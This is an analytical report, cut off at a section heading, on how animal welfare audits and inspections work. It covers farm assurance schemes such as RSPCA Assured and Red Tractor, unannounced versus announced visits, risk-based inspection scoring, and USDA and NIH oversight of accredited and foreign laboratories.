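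RSPCA Assured sends its own auditors, so a farm cannot choose a lenient one. Red Tractor relies on outside certification companies, and farms seem to have some choice over which one audits them, since Pig World refers to "the farm's chosen certification body".

### Animal Rising and Crowe

In June 2024 the campaign group Animal Rising published footage from 45 farms that it said were in the RSPCA Assured scheme. It had carried out 60 investigations in four months and alleged 280 breaches of the law and 94 of official welfare codes, according to Plant Based News' *Chris Packham Calls On RSPCA To Suspend ‘Assured’ Welfare Label*. The group said it found suffering on every farm, including chicks dying of thirst and pigs with untreated infections.

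The RSPCA sent the scheme's auditors to the farms in the footage. Eight were not members, but the RSPCA identified three other members that the activists had confused with different farms, so the auditors checked 40. The RSPCA also hired the accountancy firm Crowe to review the whole scheme. Crowe oversaw unannounced visits to 225 members, chosen at random in proportion to the species they keep, and 200 of these visits produced a full assessment.

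| | Farms in the footage | Crowe's random sample |
|---|---|---|
| Farms assessed | 40 | 200 |
| Noncompliances | 90 | 294 |
| Noncompliances per farm | 2.3 | 1.5 |
| Farms with none | 45% | 50% |
| Farms with the most | 10% had six or more | 7% had five or more |

In October 2024, Crowe's *RSPCA Assured* concluded that the scheme was "operating effectively". The RSPCA said that most of Animal Rising's allegations "were not evident on investigation", but it withdrew three of the 40 farms from the scheme and sanctioned nine others.

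Because Crowe chose farms at random, its figures are much better evidence than Animal Rising's about the average member. If 14 of 200 random farms have at least five noncompliances, roughly 280 of the 4,000 members do, give or take 140. But that estimate covers only faults that an auditor would notice and record in one visit.

Crowe was also less involved in the visits than the word "independent" may suggest. RSPCA Assured's own auditors made half of them alone, and Crowe reviewed their reports. For the other half, either an outside audit company made the visit or a Crowe employee accompanied the scheme's auditors. The scheme's auditors and the outside company recorded similar numbers of faults, which is some evidence that the scheme's auditors were not lenient.

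The visits did not check some of the standards, mainly those on record-keeping, and did not include any of the farms that Animal Rising had filmed. Most of the 25 incomplete visits failed because the site had no RSPCA Assured animals that day, but others failed because the farm refused entry or took too long to grant it. Crowe does not say how many farms did this, but it can be at most 12, since they were a minority of the 25. If all 12 had at least five noncompliances, counting them would raise the share of farms with that many from 7 to 12 percent.

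A bigger problem is that the scheme did not grade noncompliances by severity. A missing straw bale and an untreated broken leg would each count as one, so the summary does not show how many farms had an animal in serious pain. Crowe says most of the 294 noncompliances were minor or administrative. Common ones included too little straw for poultry to peck at and wet litter in hen houses. Salmon farms had the most, an average of six each, largely because of missing welfare data.

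Animal Rising's footage shows that some animals on certified farms were suffering but, like most covert filming, it does not show how common this is. The 280 breaches are allegations. A barrister who supports the campaign reviewed them, but no court has tested them. For example, nine of the 12 pig farms had pigs with docked tails. The law allows docking as a last resort, so a docked tail does not prove a breach, although docking seems more common on these farms than a last resort should be.

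Part of the dispute is about the standards rather than their enforcement. RSPCA Assured lets workers carry hens by the legs as long as they hold both, and one of the farms was licensed to keep up to 64,000 hens indoors. An auditor could therefore correctly report no breaches at a farm even if footage of it would appal most shoppers.

Auditors found at least one fault on 55 percent of the farms that activists had filmed and 50 percent of the randomly chosen farms, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The activists may have filmed fairly typical farms at their worst moments, or audits may be poor at distinguishing bad farms from ordinary ones, especially weeks or months after the filming. Grading the faults by severity would help to settle which, since the 12 farms that the RSPCA punished presumably had more serious faults than most.

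### What has changed since 2024

The RSPCA accepted all 20 of Crowe's recommendations, which included grading noncompliances and deciding in advance how to punish farms that refuse a visit. It also promised more unannounced visits, a trial of body-worn cameras and a yearly analysis of the scheme's effects. The Grocer reported in 2025 that members would get up to four visits a year instead of one audit and a follow-up.

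These changes did not satisfy the critics. A coalition of 60 campaign groups had already called for an end to the scheme, according to the BBC's *RSPCA launches review of its farm animal welfare scheme*. In December 2024 Animal Rising released footage from three member slaughterhouses and a site that kills salmon. RSPCA Assured suspended the three slaughterhouses, then expelled one and readmitted the others on condition that they accept six extra unannounced visits within a year. The RSPCA's president, Chris Packham, resigned that month.

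Farmers and shoppers mostly stayed with RSPCA Assured. Its *Together, we’re improving the lives of farmed animals* (2025) reports that the number of animals in the scheme grew by about 8 percent between 2024 and the end of 2025, when the scheme covered 26 percent of all farmed animals in the UK, including salmon. This growth measures the scheme's popularity, and a better measure of its audits would be the number of serious noncompliances per visit before and after the increase in visits.

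Covert filming has continued to find problems. In February 2026, The Independent's *‘Outdoor-bred’ RSPCA Assured pigs found ‘suffering and lame’ in farm barns* described footage of a crowded pen for sick pigs, in which one limping animal visibly deteriorated over six weeks. After the newspaper showed it the video, RSPCA Assured formally warned and sanctioned the farm. Pig industry representatives admitted that parts of the footage did not show best practice, but said the pigs were receiving medication on a vet's advice.

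More visits would help somewhat with a case like this. If a problem lasts six weeks, one randomly timed visit a year has a 12 percent chance of coinciding with it. Four visits raise the chance to about 39 percent, though the auditor would still have to look in the right pen. Even with many more visits, an auditor would be very unlikely to see a beating that lasts ten seconds.

Buyers can punish a farm faster than an assurance scheme can. A dairy farm cannot store its milk for long, so it loses money within days if its buyer stops collecting. In November 2026 the dairy company Arla stopped collecting milk over confirmed welfare failings, and Tesco suspended farms, after campaigners had again detected the problems through an undercover investigation, according to FarmingUK's *Arla and Tesco suspend dairy farms after shocking welfare allegations* (2026).

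### What can a farm change before an announced visit?

Crowe found about as many noncompliances on its unannounced visits as RSPCA Assured finds on planned ones, and took this as a sign that planned audits work. Its data do not support such a strong conclusion, because planned audits cover more standards, including detailed records, and so have more chances to find a fault. For example, if a planned audit finds 1.5 faults per farm, 0.5 of them in the records, it has found 1 in the animals and buildings. An unannounced visit that mostly skips the records and also finds 1.5 has found about 50 percent more faults in the animals and buildings. Crowe's summary does not break down the planned results, so the real difference could be large or zero.

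The two kinds of visit could also have similar results because both miss the same problems, such as rough handling at night. Members may also have been unusually careful that summer because the footage had been in the news.

Red Tractor's figures also could not show whether advance notice affects what audits find. In the pig, dairy and poultry sectors, Red Tractor's *Risk-based approach to assessments* directs unannounced visits at farms with poor records, so these visits should find more faults even if notice makes no difference. Unannounced visits were also very rare for a long time. The Grocer once reported that they made up only about 50 of the scheme's 60,000 yearly audits.

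A fair test would randomly assign farms to announced or unannounced audits and use the same checklist for both. With about 400 farms in each group, a scheme could reliably detect a rise from 50 to 60 percent in the share of farms with a fault. RSPCA Assured made around 3,700 visits in 2023, so it could run this test as part of its normal visits.

Even without a test, it is possible to say which faults a farm could hide if it had a week's notice:

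| | Easy to change in a week | Hard to change in a week |
|---|---|---|
| Buildings | Dirty pens, wet litter, missing straw | Floor space, ventilation, number of perches |
| Animals | Dead animals, a few sick ones | Docked tails, old wounds, widespread lameness |
| Staff | Rough handling in front of the auditor | Too few trained workers |
| Records | Blank entries in the farm's own log | Vets' invoices, slaughterhouse reports |

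Announced audits are therefore reasonably good at checking how a farm is built and whether a whole herd is lame, but poor at checking daily care. The certification company BSI's *Improving unannounced audit results* similarly reports, from its own audit data, that surprise audits mainly reveal problems with practices and behaviour, not systems. BSI sells audits and its advice is not specific to farms, but the pattern is unsurprising.

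An unannounced visit still gives a farm some warning if the auditor has to wait at the gate. Crowe generally allowed farms up to an hour, which is enough time to remove a dead cow, though not to cure a lame one. The food factory rules in BRCGS's *Study of BRC unannounced audits* require auditors to reach the production floor within 30 minutes.

Campaigners say they filmed this kind of preparation at Two Pools Farm, a dairy farm near Bristol that was then a member of RSPCA Assured. According to Plant Based News' *Workers 'Hit, Drag, And Swear' At Cows On Award-Winning UK Dairy Farm*, staff hurriedly removed a dead calf before an inspector for the retailer M&S arrived in November 2025. The inspector stayed ten minutes and did not enter a pen. Less than a minute after the inspector left, a worker was repeatedly hitting a calf in the face. This account comes from a coalition that wants the RSPCA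 to stop certifying such farms. If it is accurate, a surprise visit might have found the dead calf, but the worker would probably still have waited for the inspector to leave before hitting the other calf.

Surprise visits can also find better conditions than the footage showed. According to RSPCA Assured's *Pig farm investigation*, the scheme sent an investigator within 24 hours of receiving a video of one pig farm, and the investigator found clean, active pigs with plenty of straw. The video may have been unrepresentative, or the farm may have improved since the filming. The farm's producer group later cancelled its membership, so the scheme could no longer investigate.

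### Do certified farms obey the law more often?

Government inspections offer a check on the schemes that is independent of their own auditors. KilBride, Mason and colleagues (2012), in *Associations between membership of farm assurance and organic certification schemes and compliance*, matched the membership lists of British schemes against official welfare inspections from 2003 to 2008. A farm failed an inspection if it was breaking welfare law, even if no animal was visibly suffering.

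Certified farms had 32 to 56 percent lower odds of failure than other farms, depending on the species, after adjusting for the year, country, type of farm, number of animals and reason for the visit. The gap was smallest for pigs, where it could have been due to chance. The unadjusted failure rates below come from the government's version of the study, Defra's *Does membership of a Farm Assurance Scheme affect compliance with Animal Welfare*.

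| Reason for the inspection | Assured farms that failed | Farms not known to be certified that failed |
|---|---|---|
| Random check of farms that claim subsidies | 2.2% | 14.1% |
| Chosen by a risk model | 5.8% | 18.9% |
| Complaint | 31.8% | 40.9% |
| Other reason to suspect a problem | 25.2% | 41.5% |

The first row is the best guide to typical farms, and it is encouraging for the schemes, though it includes only 14 failures on assured farms. The complaints row is less favourable. When somebody complained about an assured farm, officials found it breaking the law almost a third of the time, although a private auditor had probably visited within the past year or so. Some of these problems will have started after the audit, but probably not all of them did.

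None of this proves that audits cause farms to comply. Careful farmers may be more willing to join a scheme, and Defra's report warns readers not to conclude that membership improves welfare. It also points out that the legal standard is low. A farm with caged hens and a farm with free-range hens could both get full marks from an official inspector.

Clark, Crump and colleagues (2016), in *Farm membership of voluntary welfare schemes results in better compliance with animal*, repeated the analysis with 54,201 inspections from 2007 to 2013 and found that the gap had lasted. About 90 percent of inspections at farms in a scheme found no breach of the law, compared with 80 percent at other farms. Since 2012, officials have taken membership into account when choosing which farms to inspect.

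One of their results suggests that much of the gap comes from the kind of farmer who joins. Members of herd health schemes, which test animals for disease, had 45 percent lower odds of failing a welfare inspection, compared with 43 percent lower odds for farm assurance members. If disease testing is as strongly associated with legal compliance as a yearly welfare audit is, the audit may not be what makes the difference. However, 61 percent of the farms in herd health schemes were also in a farm assurance scheme, and better health is itself an improvement in welfare, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the audit.

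However, Clark and colleagues found no link between breaking unrelated rules, such as those on ear tags, and failing welfare inspections. If certified farmers were simply more conscientious about everything, farms that broke those rules should have failed more inspections. But this was a crude measure of conscientiousness, because more than half of the farms with matching records had broken one of the rules.

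A better test would follow the same farms as they join and leave schemes, as Defra's report suggests. If a farm's failure rate falls after it joins and rises after it leaves, selection alone cannot easily explain the change. Clark and colleagues also warn that making private audits compulsory could encourage some farmers to hide animals on other land before a planned visit. Voluntary schemes may have less of this problem because reluctant farmers can stay out, unless their buyers insist on certification.

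### What happens when the farm no longer pays the auditor?

The best evidence on auditors' incentives comes from factories in India. The state of Gujarat requires heavily polluting plants to commission a yearly audit, and normally each plant chooses and pays its own auditor. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the state regulator on a two-year experiment with 473 plants. They picked half the plants at random and changed four things:

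- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept it.
- A central pool paid the auditors a flat fee, high enough to cover real measurements and a small profit.
- An independent technical team made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20 percent of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings matched the repeat readings.

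Under the old system, 29 percent of audits falsely reported that a plant's pollution was below the legal limit. Many of the invented readings were just under the limit, presumably because much lower ones might have looked suspicious. Some audits were priced below the cost of taking the measurements, so some auditors probably never took them.

The reform cut false reports of compliance by about 80 percent. Auditors who worked under both systems simultaneously reported more honestly at plants in the reformed system, so the improvement did not come from replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones. Plants in the reformed system also polluted less, by 0.21 standard deviations on average. The dirtiest plants made the largest cuts, because the regulator saved its harshest penalties for extreme violations and an accurate report put those plants at the greatest risk.

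Gujarat already had rules meant to keep auditors honest. An audit firm could not work for the same plant for more than three years in a row and could lose its licence for false reporting. These rules achieved little while the plant chose and paid the auditor and hardly anyone checked the readings.

The experiment cannot show which of the four changes mattered most, because every plant in the reformed half got all of them. Some non-experimental evidence suggests that paying auditors for accuracy helped on its own. The results may also only partly apply to farms. A second team can measure the same chimney two weeks later and expect a similar number, but a sick calf may have recovered or died by then. Farm auditors also rely on judgement, so two honest auditors will sometimes disagree.

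Red Tractor is closer to the old Gujarat system if farms can choose their certification company. RSPCA Assured already assigns its own auditors and pays them from a common fund, but it has no equivalent of the repeat readings. Blind second audits of one farm in five would take about 800 extra visits a year, which the planned increase in visits could easily include. Someone other than the scheme should choose and pay the second auditors. Crowe's review did not meet this standard, because the RSPCA hired Crowe to judge the RSPCA's own scheme.

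### Farmers' objections

Many farmers think they already face too many audits. Their unions and the industry body AHDB commissioned the UK Farm Assurance Review, and its four commissioners spent nine months collecting evidence, according to Farmers Weekly's *Review calls for ‘reset’ of UK farm assurance*. The review followed a row over Red Tractor's plan, since abandoned, to add an environmental module. In their January 2025 report, the commissioners called for a "fundamental reset", with fewer, simpler and more consistent audits, and said farmers should be the "driving voice" in developing standards, according to Farmers Guide's *It should be better than this* (2025).

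The lead commissioner, David Llewellyn, said that many farmers feel they live in a "permanent state of jeopardy", because a single audit can decide whether their business can operate. He also said that many struggle to see any benefit, according to Farmers Guardian's *Farm assurance 'reset' required to rebuild farmers' confidence*. Meat Management reports that farmers' frustration varied by sector, and that schemes in the devolved nations worked better than UK-wide ones.

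Farmers' complaint is partly about duplication. Some farms have an assurance audit, a retailer's own visits and occasionally an official inspection, all checking similar things. The one retailer in Clark and colleagues' study visited its farms twice a year on top of their other audits. Farmers also complain, fairly, about inconsistency, since it is hard to prepare for an audit if auditors interpret the same standard differently.

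Red Tractor (2025) accepted the call for fewer and simpler audits, and The Grocer reported that Red Tractor had begun to introduce them. In their final progress report in May 2026, the commissioners found "still room for improvement" and said that some sectors were moving slowly, according to Farmers Guardian's *'Still room for improvement', says final Farm Assurance Review report*.

RSPCA Assured's plan for up to four visits a year could be compatible with the review, though it seems to go against it. Much of the burden of audits comes from paperwork, which is also the main reason they need notice. Crowe suggested that farms send in more data between visits, so that auditors could arrive unannounced and spend their time looking at animals. Two surprise visits of an hour each might then bother a farmer less than a full day going through files, and they would reveal more about daily care.

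The pig industry's response suggests that farmers might accept unannounced audits. In Farmers Weekly's *RSPCA to increase unannounced farm inspections*, Lizzie Wilson of the National Pig Association called them an inconvenience but also a reminder to keep up standards all year. She wanted their frequency to be proportionate and based on risk.

Giving farmers the main say over standards is harder to defend. Shoppers pay extra for a label because they expect it to restrain farmers, but a standard written by farmers may be one that nearly every farm already meets. Even a careful audit would then find few faults. Schemes should still listen to farmers about which rules are impractical, because farmers know this better than anyone.

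## When few sites can be visited, does choosing them by risk work?

Choosing sites by risk finds more failures than choosing them at random, but on British farms a risk model helped only modestly, and complaints were a much better guide. Farm inspectors rely heavily on such methods because they visit so few farms.

### How rarely officials visit farms

Officials inspected 2.2 percent of UK farms in 2024, down from 2.53 percent the year before, according to Webb (2025) in *Report demands animal law enforcement reform*. The Animal Law Foundation, a legal campaign group, collects these figures, largely through freedom of information requests. An earlier edition of its report, *The Enforcement Problem*, gives 2.5 percent for 2022 and 2023. Faunalytics' *Enforcing U.K. Laws To Protect Farmed Animals* lists some weaknesses in the data that the foundation acknowledges: authorities defined a farm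 in different ways, some replies were incomplete, and several authorities sometimes dealt with the same case.

If officials visit 3 percent of farms a year, each farm gets a visit about every 33 years on average. If they chose the farms at random each year, 37 percent would go 33 years without a visit.

German and Austrian figures are similar. Deutscher Bundestag's *Vollzug von Tier- und Verbraucherschutzrecht* (2018), a government answer to parliament, gives each German state's average interval between inspections from 2009 to 2017. Weighted by the number of farms, the intervals average about 26 years. Austrian law requires officials to check at least 2 percent of farms a year, but Upper Austria checked only 1.58 percent in 2018, according to Pfotenhilfe's *Leiden in Österreich 2,5 Millionen Schweine fast ohne Kontrollen?* (2026), a campaign group's press release that cites the national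 audit court.

| Place | Period | Farms inspected per year | Average years between visits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upper Austria | 2018 | 1.6% | 63 |
| Bavaria | 2009–17 | 2.1% | 48 |
| United Kingdom | 2024 | 2.2% | 45 |
| Schleswig-Holstein | 2009–17 | 2.7% | 37 |
| Lower Saxony | 2009–17 | 4.8% | 21 |
| North Rhine-Westphalia | 2009–17 | 6.8% | 15 |
| Lower Saxony | 2024 | 11.0% | 9 |
| Berlin | 2009–17 | 38% | 3 |

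The German government warned that its figures do not allow a meaningful comparison between states, because they do not account for each farm's size or risk. Berlin had only 167 farms, while Bavaria had nearly 148,000. A state that visits a few very large farms may reach more animals than one that visits many small ones.

Lower Saxony inspected a larger share of its farms in 2024 than in 2017, mostly because fewer farms were subject to inspection. Officials inspected 5,263 farms in 2024, according to the Niedersächsischer Landtag's *Kontrollen landwirtschaftlicher Betriebe durch Veterinärämter* (2025), up from 4,487 in 2017. Over the same period, the number of farms subject to inspection fell from 85,756 to 47,929, perhaps partly because the state changed how it counts them. The inspection rate rose from about 5 percent to about 11 percent, but would have reached only about 6 percent if the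 number of farms had stayed the same.

### How a risk score works

EU law requires authorities to base the frequency of farm inspections on risk. A risk score does this by combining what officials know about each farm into one number, so that they can start at the top of the list. Useful information includes:

- **Species and numbers.** In 2024, Lower Saxony's inspectors found violations at 48 percent of the pig farms they visited, but at only 22 percent of farms with laying hens. A fault on a large farm also affects more animals.
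- **Past record.** A farm that neglected sick animals last year may still lack the staff to care for them.
- **Complaints.** A neighbour, vet or employee may have seen something that officials have not.
- **Deaths and slaughter findings.** If many pigs from one farm die early or arrive at the slaughterhouse with infected wounds, the farm probably has a problem.

Niedersächsischer Landtag's *Kontrollen landwirtschaftlicher Betriebe durch das LAVES* (2026) describes how Lower Saxony's food safety office builds a score for the animal feed checks tied to EU farm payments. Each year it starts with about 250 possible criteria and uses earlier inspection results to narrow them to between five and 15. In 2025 these included violations in the past three years, the number of pigs compared with the average farm, the number of cattle per hectare, membership of a certification scheme, and growing fewer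 than three kinds of crop. Growing few crops doesn't have to cause violations to be included, as long as farms that do so have tended to have more or fewer of them.

Suppose an authority oversees 1,000 farms, 100 of which are failing, and can make 30 visits a year. If it picks farms at random, it should find about three of the failing ones. If it uses a risk score that makes each visit three times as likely to reach a failing farm, it should find about nine. That is a big improvement from the same number of visits, but it leaves 91 failing farms undiscovered. Even if every visit reached a failing farm, 70 would remain undiscovered.

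### Do real scores predict violations?

KilBride, Mason and colleagues studied British farm inspections from 2003 to 2008, which provide a rough test because officials recorded why they visited each farm. Among farms not known to be certified, 14.1 percent failed random checks, 18.9 percent failed when a risk model had selected them, and 40.9 percent failed after a complaint. Inspectors therefore found failing farms only a third more often with the risk model than at random, but nearly three times as often after complaints. At those rates, 30 visits of each kind would uncover about four failing farms at random, six with the model and 12 after complaints.

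These rates don't adjust for species or farm size, and the random checks covered only farms that claimed subsidies. Newer models may be better. The model beat random selection by more on certified farms, but very few of them failed a random check, so that comparison is less certain.

The German figures are harder to interpret. If risk scores work well, a state that inspects a smaller share of its farms should find violations at a larger share of those it visits, because it visits only the riskiest. In 2017 Schleswig-Holstein inspected 3 percent of its farms and found violations at 34 percent of those. North Rhine-Westphalia inspected 8 percent and found violations at 16 percent. But Bavaria inspected 2 percent and found violations at 21 percent. Bavaria's farms may be better, or its inspectors more lenient.

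Another possibility is that much of Bavaria was not choosing farms by risk. Antenne Bayern's *Rechnungshof kritisiert Veterinärkontrollen in Bayern* reports that the state's audit court more recently found that only some of the responsible authorities plan their checks by risk. The court also found that 8 to 13 percent of veterinary service posts were permanently vacant.

Bavaria has tried to do better by choosing farms centrally, starting with checks for animal disease. The ministry promised to evaluate how precisely its pilots picked out risky farms. It later called the disease pilot a success and made it routine, but the auditors had still not seen the results, according to Bayerischer Oberster Rechnungshof's *Veterinärkontrollen bei der landwirtschaftlichen Nutztierhaltung* (2025). The ministry did report that officials had visited 824 of the 888 pig farms selected for 2023, but this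 doesn't show whether the right farms were selected.

Lower Saxony could easily test its feed score, because German rules require it to choose some farms at random. If inspectors found problems about as often at those farms as at farms chosen by score, the score would be useless for choosing farms. The state's feed inspectors made 2,520 farm visits from 2021 to 2025 and found problems at 226 of them, or 9 percent, but the state has not published separate rates for the two kinds of visit.

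### How a score can repeat past neglect

A risk score based on past violations has a serious flaw, because only farms that inspectors have visited can have violations on record. A farm that nobody has inspected for 30 years looks as clean as one that has passed 30 inspections.

The same problem can affect whole regions. Suppose the 1,000 farms are split equally between north and south, and 10 percent are failing in each. Last year inspectors happened to make 20 visits in the north and 10 in the south, so they found two failing farms in the north and one in the south. If the authority now divides its visits in proportion to recorded failures, it will repeat the same split and probably get the same result. After ten years the north will have twice as many recorded violations, which will look like strong evidence that its farms are worse.

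Dividing failures by visits corrects the error in this example, because the rate is 10 percent in both regions. But if the authority had made no visits in the south, it could not calculate a rate there. Adding points to a farm's score for every year since its last visit would help, since even a low-scoring farm would eventually reach the top of the list.

The most reliable solution is to keep some visits random. The table below uses the same 1,000 farms and 30 visits a year, and assumes that visits based on the score find a failing farm 30 percent of the time. The last column shows what the authority could conclude from five years of random visits about the overall failure rate, which is actually 10 percent.

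| Share of visits chosen at random | Failing farms found per year | Random visits in five years | Likely range for the failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 9 | 0 | No estimate |
| 20% | 7.8 | 30 | 3–26% |
| 50% | 6 | 75 | 5–19% |
| 100% | 3 | 150 | 6–16% |

A small authority that makes random visits finds fewer problems and still learns little. A large one can spare the visits more easily. If it makes 5,000 visits a year and chooses a fifth of them at random, it can narrow the range to between 8 and 12 percent in a single year. In Lower Saxony's feed checks, the random share used to be 20 to 25 percent, and since 2026 it can be as high as 50 percent.

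Random visits also discourage violations. A farmer who has worked out that his farm scores low might otherwise feel safe cutting back on staff.

### Warnings that do not need an earlier visit

Complaints and slaughter records can alert inspectors to farms they have never visited. According to the Food Standards Agency, official vets in slaughterhouses in England and Wales refer suspected breaches on farms to the responsible authorities.

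Austria's main farm label, run by the marketing body AMA, has begun to use slaughter findings more systematically. According to Krone's *Mehr Kontrolle in Ställen für weniger Tierleid*, AMA can order an extra visit to a pig farm if its animals repeatedly show inflammation or injuries. AMA plans to extend the system to beef cattle and poultry and to add an anonymous tip line. The scheme is voluntary for farms, so it can't replace official inspection.

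Slaughter data also miss animals that never reach a slaughterhouse. Krone reports that about 400 pigs died over several months on an Austrian farm outside the scheme, and that another 500 are missing. Records of injuries at slaughter would not have revealed those deaths, although a sudden drop in the number of pigs sent to slaughter might have. Pfotenhilfe, apparently describing the same case, says that police went to the farm but the owner did not open the door, and that they returned a week later with an official vet. The group argues that officials could have entered at once because Austrian law does not require them to have a search warrant.

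Only 54 percent of complaints to British councils in 2024 led to an inspection, according to Webb. Some complaints are vague or malicious, and officials presumably follow up the more credible ones, so inspecting the rest would probably reveal fewer violations. But even if the ignored complaints were only half as reliable as those in the older British study, about 20 percent would lead inspectors to a failing farm, which is slightly better than the risk model's rate.

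### APHIS's algorithm

APHIS calls its scoring method the Risk-Based Inspection System. An algorithm in its eFile database uses several criteria, including past compliance, to set each site's minimum inspection frequency and calculate when its next inspection is due.

The wrong due dates that the USDA Office of Inspector General found in 2025 are worse than ordinary delays, because a risk score affects animals only by changing when an inspector arrives. If APHIS correctly identifies a kennel as high-risk but gets the inspection date wrong by a year, the dogs may be no better off than if APHIS had never scored the kennel. The auditors appear to have chosen the breeders in this part of their review because they had many noncompliances, so many of the late visits were probably at kennels that APHIS should have been visiting most often.

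Violations that inspectors leave out of their reports also weaken the system. Since the algorithm uses past compliance, each omission makes a site look safer than it is and may delay the next visit.

APHIS told the auditors that it was working with a contractor to correct the due dates. It also promised regular reviews of the system and new criteria for how often to inspect. Its plan did not include random visits or a test of whether sites with high scores have more violations.

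APHIS seems to concentrate its visits on a minority of sites. In 2024 it inspected fewer than a third of the more than 17,500 sites it oversaw, according to the ASPCA's *2024 USDA Enforcement Report* (2025). It made about 9,700 inspections that year, so the inspected sites would have averaged at least 1.7 each. But the ASPCA may have left out some types of visit, such as announced inspections for new licences, in which case visits were less concentrated than these figures suggest.

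### The unpublished policy on accredited laboratories

Regulators can also treat private accreditation as a sign of low risk. In 2018 USDA asked the public whether it should inspect AAALAC-accredited laboratories less thoroughly. It received more than 35,000 comments, mostly opposed, and announced that it would not adopt the idea, according to *Secret Policy Uncovered Under the Freedom of Information Act* (2021), a press release from Harvard Law School's Animal Law & Policy Clinic, whose lawyers represented two animal protection groups.

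In 2019 APHIS adopted a version of the idea without telling the public. It instructed inspectors to examine only one aspect of an accredited laboratory: the animals, the buildings or the records. They could look at just a sample of one. They had to make a full inspection if the laboratory asked for one, but could not choose to make one themselves. When some inspectors asked whether they could, APHIS refused because it would not be "fair" to the laboratories. APHIS also forbade inspectors to ask whether a laboratory was accredited, according to the Animal Legal Defense Fund's *Challenging the USDA’s Secret Policy on Laboratory Inspections*.

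Under this policy, an inspector could check the paperwork and leave without seeing an animal. If inspectors chose one of the three aspects at random each year, 30 percent of accredited laboratories would go three years without an inspector examining their animals.

The policy became public in May 2021. Brett Richey, a Harvard law student, found it among more than a thousand pages that USDA had released after a records lawsuit. USDA had recently told a federal judge, in a separate case about laboratory primates, that its inspectors examined "all areas of care and treatment" covered by the Act. After the release, USDA filed a notice with the court to clarify that statement.

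The Animal Legal Defense Fund and another group, Rise for Animals, brought the 2022 lawsuit over the policy. The court dismissed it because the groups lacked standing, which requires a plaintiff to show that the policy harms it directly, according to Rise for Animals' *Rise’s Data Sinks Industry’s Narrative in Science Magazine* (2025). The court therefore did not decide whether partial inspections are legal. It may be hard to find another plaintiff with standing, since accredited laboratories benefit from the policy and the animals cannot sue. Congress could settle the matter by stating in the Act that the yearly inspection must be full.

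### Do accredited laboratories comply better?

USDA defended the policy by telling Science magazine that accredited laboratories "generally have better compliance records". Rise for Animals disputes this, pointing to more than 14,000 inspection records from 2014 to 2025. Accredited laboratories made up about 42 percent of those inspected but received 485 of the 659 direct and critical citations (more than 73 percent). On average, an accredited laboratory had almost four times as many of these citations as an unaccredited one.

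Size could explain at least part of this, since large institutions have more chances to make a serious mistake and can more easily afford accreditation. If accredited laboratories have about four times as many animals on average, the two groups have about the same rate of serious citations per animal, and if the multiple is higher, the accredited laboratories have the lower rate. Rise for Animals does not give the number of animals, but laboratories report it to USDA every year for the species the Act covers, so researchers could calculate the rates.

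A 2014 study of USDA inspection reports, cited by Harvard Law School's Animal Law & Policy Clinic, found that accredited laboratories had significantly more noncompliances on average than unaccredited ones. The study controlled for the number of animals at each site, so size probably doesn't fully explain the difference. But it included minor violations as well as serious ones, and laboratories with the same number of animals may do very different work. For example, surgery on monkeys can go wrong in more ways than drawing blood from rabbits.

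Differences in reporting and inspection could also distort the comparison. Americans for Medical Progress, a group that defends animal research, argues that some of the citations should not count, apparently because the laboratories reported the problems themselves. If accredited laboratories report more of their own mistakes, their records will make their care look worse than it is. But inspectors have looked at only part of most accredited laboratories since 2019, so they have probably missed some violations there.

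Even if size explained the whole gap, that would be a poor reason to inspect accredited laboratories less thoroughly. The number of violations per animal is a fair way to judge whether accreditation works, but an inspector with one day should go where they are likely to find the most serious problems, which on these figures is usually an accredited laboratory.

### When should good performers get fewer inspections?

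Earned recognition makes sense when a private scheme identifies sites that follow the rules. At the failure rates found in the British random checks, moving 100 visits from certified farms to uncertified ones would uncover about 14 failing farms instead of two. The change would also spare careful farmers an extra visit and give others a reason to join a scheme.

These benefits do not require exempting certified sites. British officials merely take scheme membership into account, and Lower Saxony's feed score in 2025 used certification as one of several factors. A certified farm with recent violations can therefore still rank near the top of the list.

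AAALAC accreditation is harder for a regulator to rely on. AAALAC visits only once every three years and does not send its findings to USDA, according to the Animal Legal Defense Fund. A laboratory can also stay accredited for two years or more before correcting deficiencies. APHIS is thus reducing its own inspections based on reports it doesn't receive. Kevin Shea, a former head of APHIS, nevertheless told Science that it is "inevitable" that USDA will defer to AAALAC even more.

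If APHIS wants to keep lighter inspections, it should offer them only to laboratories that hand over their latest AAALAC report, and withdraw them after any direct or critical noncompliance. It should also fully inspect a random tenth of accredited laboratories each year, without notice. If 42 percent of the 897 registered research facilities are accredited, this would take about 38 visits a year. After a few years, APHIS could compare the results with those from full inspections of unaccredited laboratories of similar size that do similar work. If the accredited laboratories did no better, APHIS should go back to fully inspecting all of the accredited ones.

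## What happens to oversight when the work is done abroad?

A government can't send inspectors into a foreign laboratory, farm or slaughterhouse without permission, so it relies mostly on documents signed by the site or by officials in the host country. Few of those documents are checked on site. There is some evidence that strict rules move egg production elsewhere, but very little on whether they move primate research.

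APHIS inspectors have no right to enter laboratories outside the United States. In Thailand, for example, they would need the agreement of the government or the laboratory. A government can still put pressure on foreign sites by attaching conditions to research grants, refusing imports, or regulating companies based on its own territory. The US Food and Drug Administration gets its inspectors into foreign drug factories because it can keep a factory's drugs out of the American market if the factory turns them away. Those inspections concern drug quality, but the same approach could work for animal welfare.

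### What NIH asks of foreign laboratories

Between fiscal years 2011 and 2021, the National Institutes of Health gave about 200 foreign institutions roughly $2.2 billion for projects involving animals, according to GAO's *Animal Use in Research* (2023). That figure covers whole projects, so the animal work itself cost less.

Each foreign laboratory first needs a "foreign assurance" approved by OLAW, which usually lasts five years. In it, the laboratory promises to follow a set of international principles on animal research and certifies that it obeys its own country's animal laws. OLAW checks that the laboratory has listed all of those laws, and can negotiate extra protections if the laws look too weak.

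Oversight of NIH-funded animal research abroad depends on who holds the grant. Suppose a laboratory in Peru tests a malaria drug on monkeys. If an American university holds the grant and pays the Peruvian laboratory to do the work, the university's animal care committee is responsible for approving and overseeing it. The committee may accept a Peruvian committee's approval as its own, and it need not send NIH the results of its reviews. If the Peruvian laboratory holds the grant, NIH does not require an animal care committee.

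NIH officials told GAO that they knew of no authority to impose such committees on foreign recipients, though they had not asked the Justice Department for an opinion. They added that many countries have ethics committees that do a similar job. The White Coat Waste Project, which campaigns against public funding of animal experiments, was suing NIH over the exemption at the time.

### What NIH checked

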